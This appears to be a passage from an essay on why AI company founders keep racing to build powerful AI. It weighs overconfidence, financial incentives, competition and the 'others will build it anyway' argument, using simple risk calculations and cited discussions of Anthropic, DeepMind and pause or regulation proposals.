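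Overconfidence would make a difference if firms would slow down on learning the true risk. Two firms that thought the risk was 3% a year when it was really 10% would race by mistake, and correcting their beliefs could stop them. If the risk really were 3%, they would race even though their beliefs were accurate.

In January 2026 an interviewer at Davos asked Hassabis whether he would support a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. He said, "I think so." Amodei said he would prefer that as well, but that an enforceable agreement was very hard to get. Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* (2026) opens with this exchange. In the paper, two firms develop a technology until each decides to stop for good.

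If each firm sees at once when the other stops, two clear-sighted competitors can go as far as a deluded firm would, but no further. The deluded firm keeps wrongly believing that its rival is about to stop, so it keeps overrating the profit from continuing. An outsider therefore can't always tell from how far the companies go whether their leaders are deluded or just competing. The delusion in the model is about profit, though, and the firms know the danger.

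*Racing to Ruin* also considers two firms that can't immediately tell when the other has stopped, and that suspect the other might never stop. If the suspicion is strong enough, both firms race until there is a disaster, even if neither is that reckless. The founders' long habit of distrusting one another could therefore cause as much harm as overconfidence.

### Money

Money gives a founder a reason to continue even without a rival. Suppose that going ahead would raise the value of a founder's shares by $5 billion and the chance that everyone dies by one percentage point. Even if he values his own life at $10 billion, his expected loss is $100 million, a fiftieth of what he gains. For the 8 billion people alive, the expected loss is 80 million lives. He could judge all of this correctly and still go ahead if he cares little enough about other people compared with himself.

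Dubach's *Two Anthropics* reports that Anthropic raised $124 million in its first big funding round in May 2021, and that investors valued it at $380 billion by February 2026. *Artificially incautious* reports that Zuckerberg was luring researchers to Meta with nine-figure pay. This shows that money can decide which company a researcher works for, but it is weaker evidence of why they work on AI, because the people Meta wanted were already doing so.

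Some critics think money explains why Anthropic changed its safety promises. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* notes that the company's first safety policy, in September 2023, committed it to pause if its models advanced faster than its ability to keep them safe. Anthropic was then worth around $4 billion. In February 2026, when it was worth nearly a hundred times as much, it replaced the commitment with goals that it publishes and grades itself on. The timing fits the critics' explanation, but by then Anthropic's models and those of its rivals had also improved enormously, and both changes meant that Anthropic would give up more by pausing.

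Spending on computing adds another pressure, because a company has to order data centres years before it knows how much it will earn. Fortune (2026) reports that Amodei said in February 2026 the spending could be "ruinous" if forecasts are even slightly off. The Decoder quotes his example, in which a company buys $1 trillion of computing to start at the end of 2027. If its revenue came to $800 billion, he said, nothing could save it from bankruptcy.

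After placing such an order, a chief executive who wants to delay a model for safety has to consider whether the company would survive the lost sales. Someone who was too optimistic about revenue can therefore be unable to put safety first, even with an accurate view of the danger. Replacing the chief executive at that point wouldn't help much, because the company would still owe the money.

Amodei says he worries about this. He also says some competitors "don't really understand the risks they're taking", meaning financial risks. The remark could reflect overplacement, or he could be right about his competitors.

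He also rejects the idea that money explains his warnings. Fortune (2026) quotes him as saying, "Warning about risks is not in our commercial interest." That may be true, but a warning costs much less than a delay, so it is weak evidence that he would put safety ahead of money. All of Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, which is better evidence. But the remaining 20% could still be worth billions, and giving money away doesn't make fame or power less attractive.

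Ordinary incentives are probably enough to explain why most people in the industry carry on. They explain less about the people at the top, who would be rich for life if they stopped tomorrow. If money were all they wanted, each further billion should matter less to them than the last, and some should have lost interest by now.

### "Others will build it anyway"

When asked why he builds something dangerous, Amodei mainly answers that others would build it without him. In his early 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, he wrote that if one company didn't build powerful AI, others would do so nearly as fast, and if democracies stopped, authoritarian countries would continue. In November he again called stopping or pausing "infeasible and undesirable". He can point to close competition, writing in a passage that StanislavKrym quotes that American frontier companies are rarely more than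 a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

The argument leaves more open than it seems to, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a rival has a 90% chance of building powerful AI, and a 15% chance of causing a disaster if it does. If a cautious founder stays out, the overall chance of disaster is 0.9 × 15%, or 13.5%. The founder believes his own company would have only a 10% chance of causing a disaster.

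| What the founder does | Overall chance of disaster |
|---|---|
| Stays out | 13.5% |
| Enters and completely replaces the rival | 10% |
| Enters with a 30% chance of winning, and the rival is now certain to build | 13.5% |
| The same, but the race adds two percentage points of risk | 15.5% |
| Enters but is no safer than the rival, with no added risk from the race | 15% |

Entering is clearly right if the founder replaces the rival, but a new company usually joins its rivals instead. With a 30% chance of winning, its five-point safety advantage reduces the risk by 1.5 points. If its entry also raises the rival's chance of building from 90% to 100%, that adds 10% of 15%, or 1.5 points, so the overall risk doesn't change. If competition also makes both companies hurry, the founder's entry increases the risk.

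In general, let *w* be the founder's chance of winning, *s* the risk if he wins, *r* the risk if the rival wins, *b* the chance that the rival would build without him, and *d* the risk that the race adds. Entering reduces the overall risk only if:

*w* × (*r* − *s*) > (1 − *b*) × *r* + *d*.

Even if the rival was certain to build, a company with a 30% chance of winning does net harm if its entry lowers the risk by 1.5 percentage points but the race raises it by two. So "others will build it anyway" doesn't justify entering unless the founder's company is enough safer than the rival to offset the risk added by the race.

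Overplacement could be decisive here. Suppose that the founder is right about AI, his rival and the race, but thinks his own company's risk is 3% when it is really 10%. He enters because he believes that doing so lowers the overall chance of disaster from 13.5% to 13.4%, but it actually raises it to 15.5%.

Amodei would object that these numbers omit the "Race to the Top", his hope that rivals will copy Anthropic's precautions. If such copying cut the rival's risk from 15% to 12%, the overall chance of disaster would be 13.4% even with the two points added by the race, slightly lower than if the founder stayed out. But this estimate also depends on the founder's opinion of himself, since he can easily overrate his influence on competitors. Amodei accepts that seeking influence has a drawback, because the leading company has the most influence and "being ahead also accelerates the field".

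*Against racing to AGI* (2025) questions whether rivals' behaviour is as fixed as this argument requires. It argues that people overestimate the benefits of racing, and that racing makes opponents more likely to race too. If so, each founder who enters because others will build it gives the next founder more reason to enter on the same grounds.

Founders can also campaign for a slowdown, whether or not they enter. Lifland wants development to pause as soon as possible and resume only if a serious attempt to negotiate a slowdown with China fails. In the example, cutting the chance that the rival builds from 90% to 67% would do as much good as replacing the rival completely. One founder probably couldn't achieve that by campaigning, but few founders could replace Google either. Mowshowitz's *On The Adolescence of Technology* criticises Amodei for ruling out most such efforts by saying that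 others will go ahead regardless.

### Observations that would separate the explanations

If competition drives a company, it should slow down when its rivals fall far behind, while a company whose leaders see little danger should keep going. Anthropic's revised policy fits the competition explanation. According to Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge, Says It Will Race Rivals*, which cites Axios, the company now promises to delay dangerous models only for as long as it believes it has "a significant lead". Because leads are only a few months, this promise may never be tested. Anthropic did announce a delay in November without a commanding lead, which is weak evidence against the idea that competition leaves its leaders no choice.

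We can infer less about overconfidence from a company in second or third place. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the firm that is behind keeps racing even in outcomes where the leader pauses, because catching up adds nothing to the danger. Racing from behind is therefore not a sign that a company's leaders are overconfident.

Leaders' reactions to a joint pause are better evidence, since no company would fall behind its rivals. The 2023 letter that Musk signed proposed a six-month pause for every developer. In September 2026, Amodei explained that he thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling later ones. Whether or not he was right, his reason was a belief about the technology rather than a worry that rivals would cheat, so competition doesn't fully explain his position.

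Support for binding rules is harder to interpret. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei asked for compulsory outside testing of the most powerful models and for government power to block their release. Someone trapped in a race should want such rules, but the Chicago economists point out that purely self-interested firms may want them too, because common rules relieve the pressure to cut corners. In *Anthropic Armageddon*, Miller sees regulation as a "protective moat" around Anthropic's business.

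The details of a proposal can help separate these motives. A company trying to keep out competitors would want rules that cost small firms more, whereas Amodei's would apply only above a threshold of computing power. That spares most small developers, though it would still burden a newcomer trying to reach the frontier. A founder who overestimates the safety of his own models would also support outside testing, because he expects them to pass. Amodei's response if a regulator blocks one of Anthropic's own models would be more revealing.

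A founder's attitude to legal liability would help show whether he is overconfident or greedy. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* argues that well-designed liability would deter developers from releasing unsafe AI. A founder who is sure that his models are safe would probably have little objection to promising to pay for any disaster they cause, while one who knows the danger and accepts it for the money would probably resist. A founder could also resist for better reasons, such as fear of frivolous lawsuits, so it would help to know which kinds of harm he refuses to pay for.

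Founders' behaviour before there was a race is the hardest thing to explain by competition. These models all start with competitors already in place, so they can explain why companies cut corners but not why anyone founded them. When OpenAI began in 2015, its founders could cite Google as a rival. Hassabis, Legg and Suleyman had no rival like that when they started DeepMind in 2010, and nobody was offering the sums that AI companies raise today. Legg said a year later that the risk of extinction might be 5% or 50%. The three may have been overconfident, but they may also have been curious, hopeful about the benefits, or convinced that somebody would build AGI eventually. AGI also seemed far enough away in 2010 that starting a company to work on it committed them to very little.
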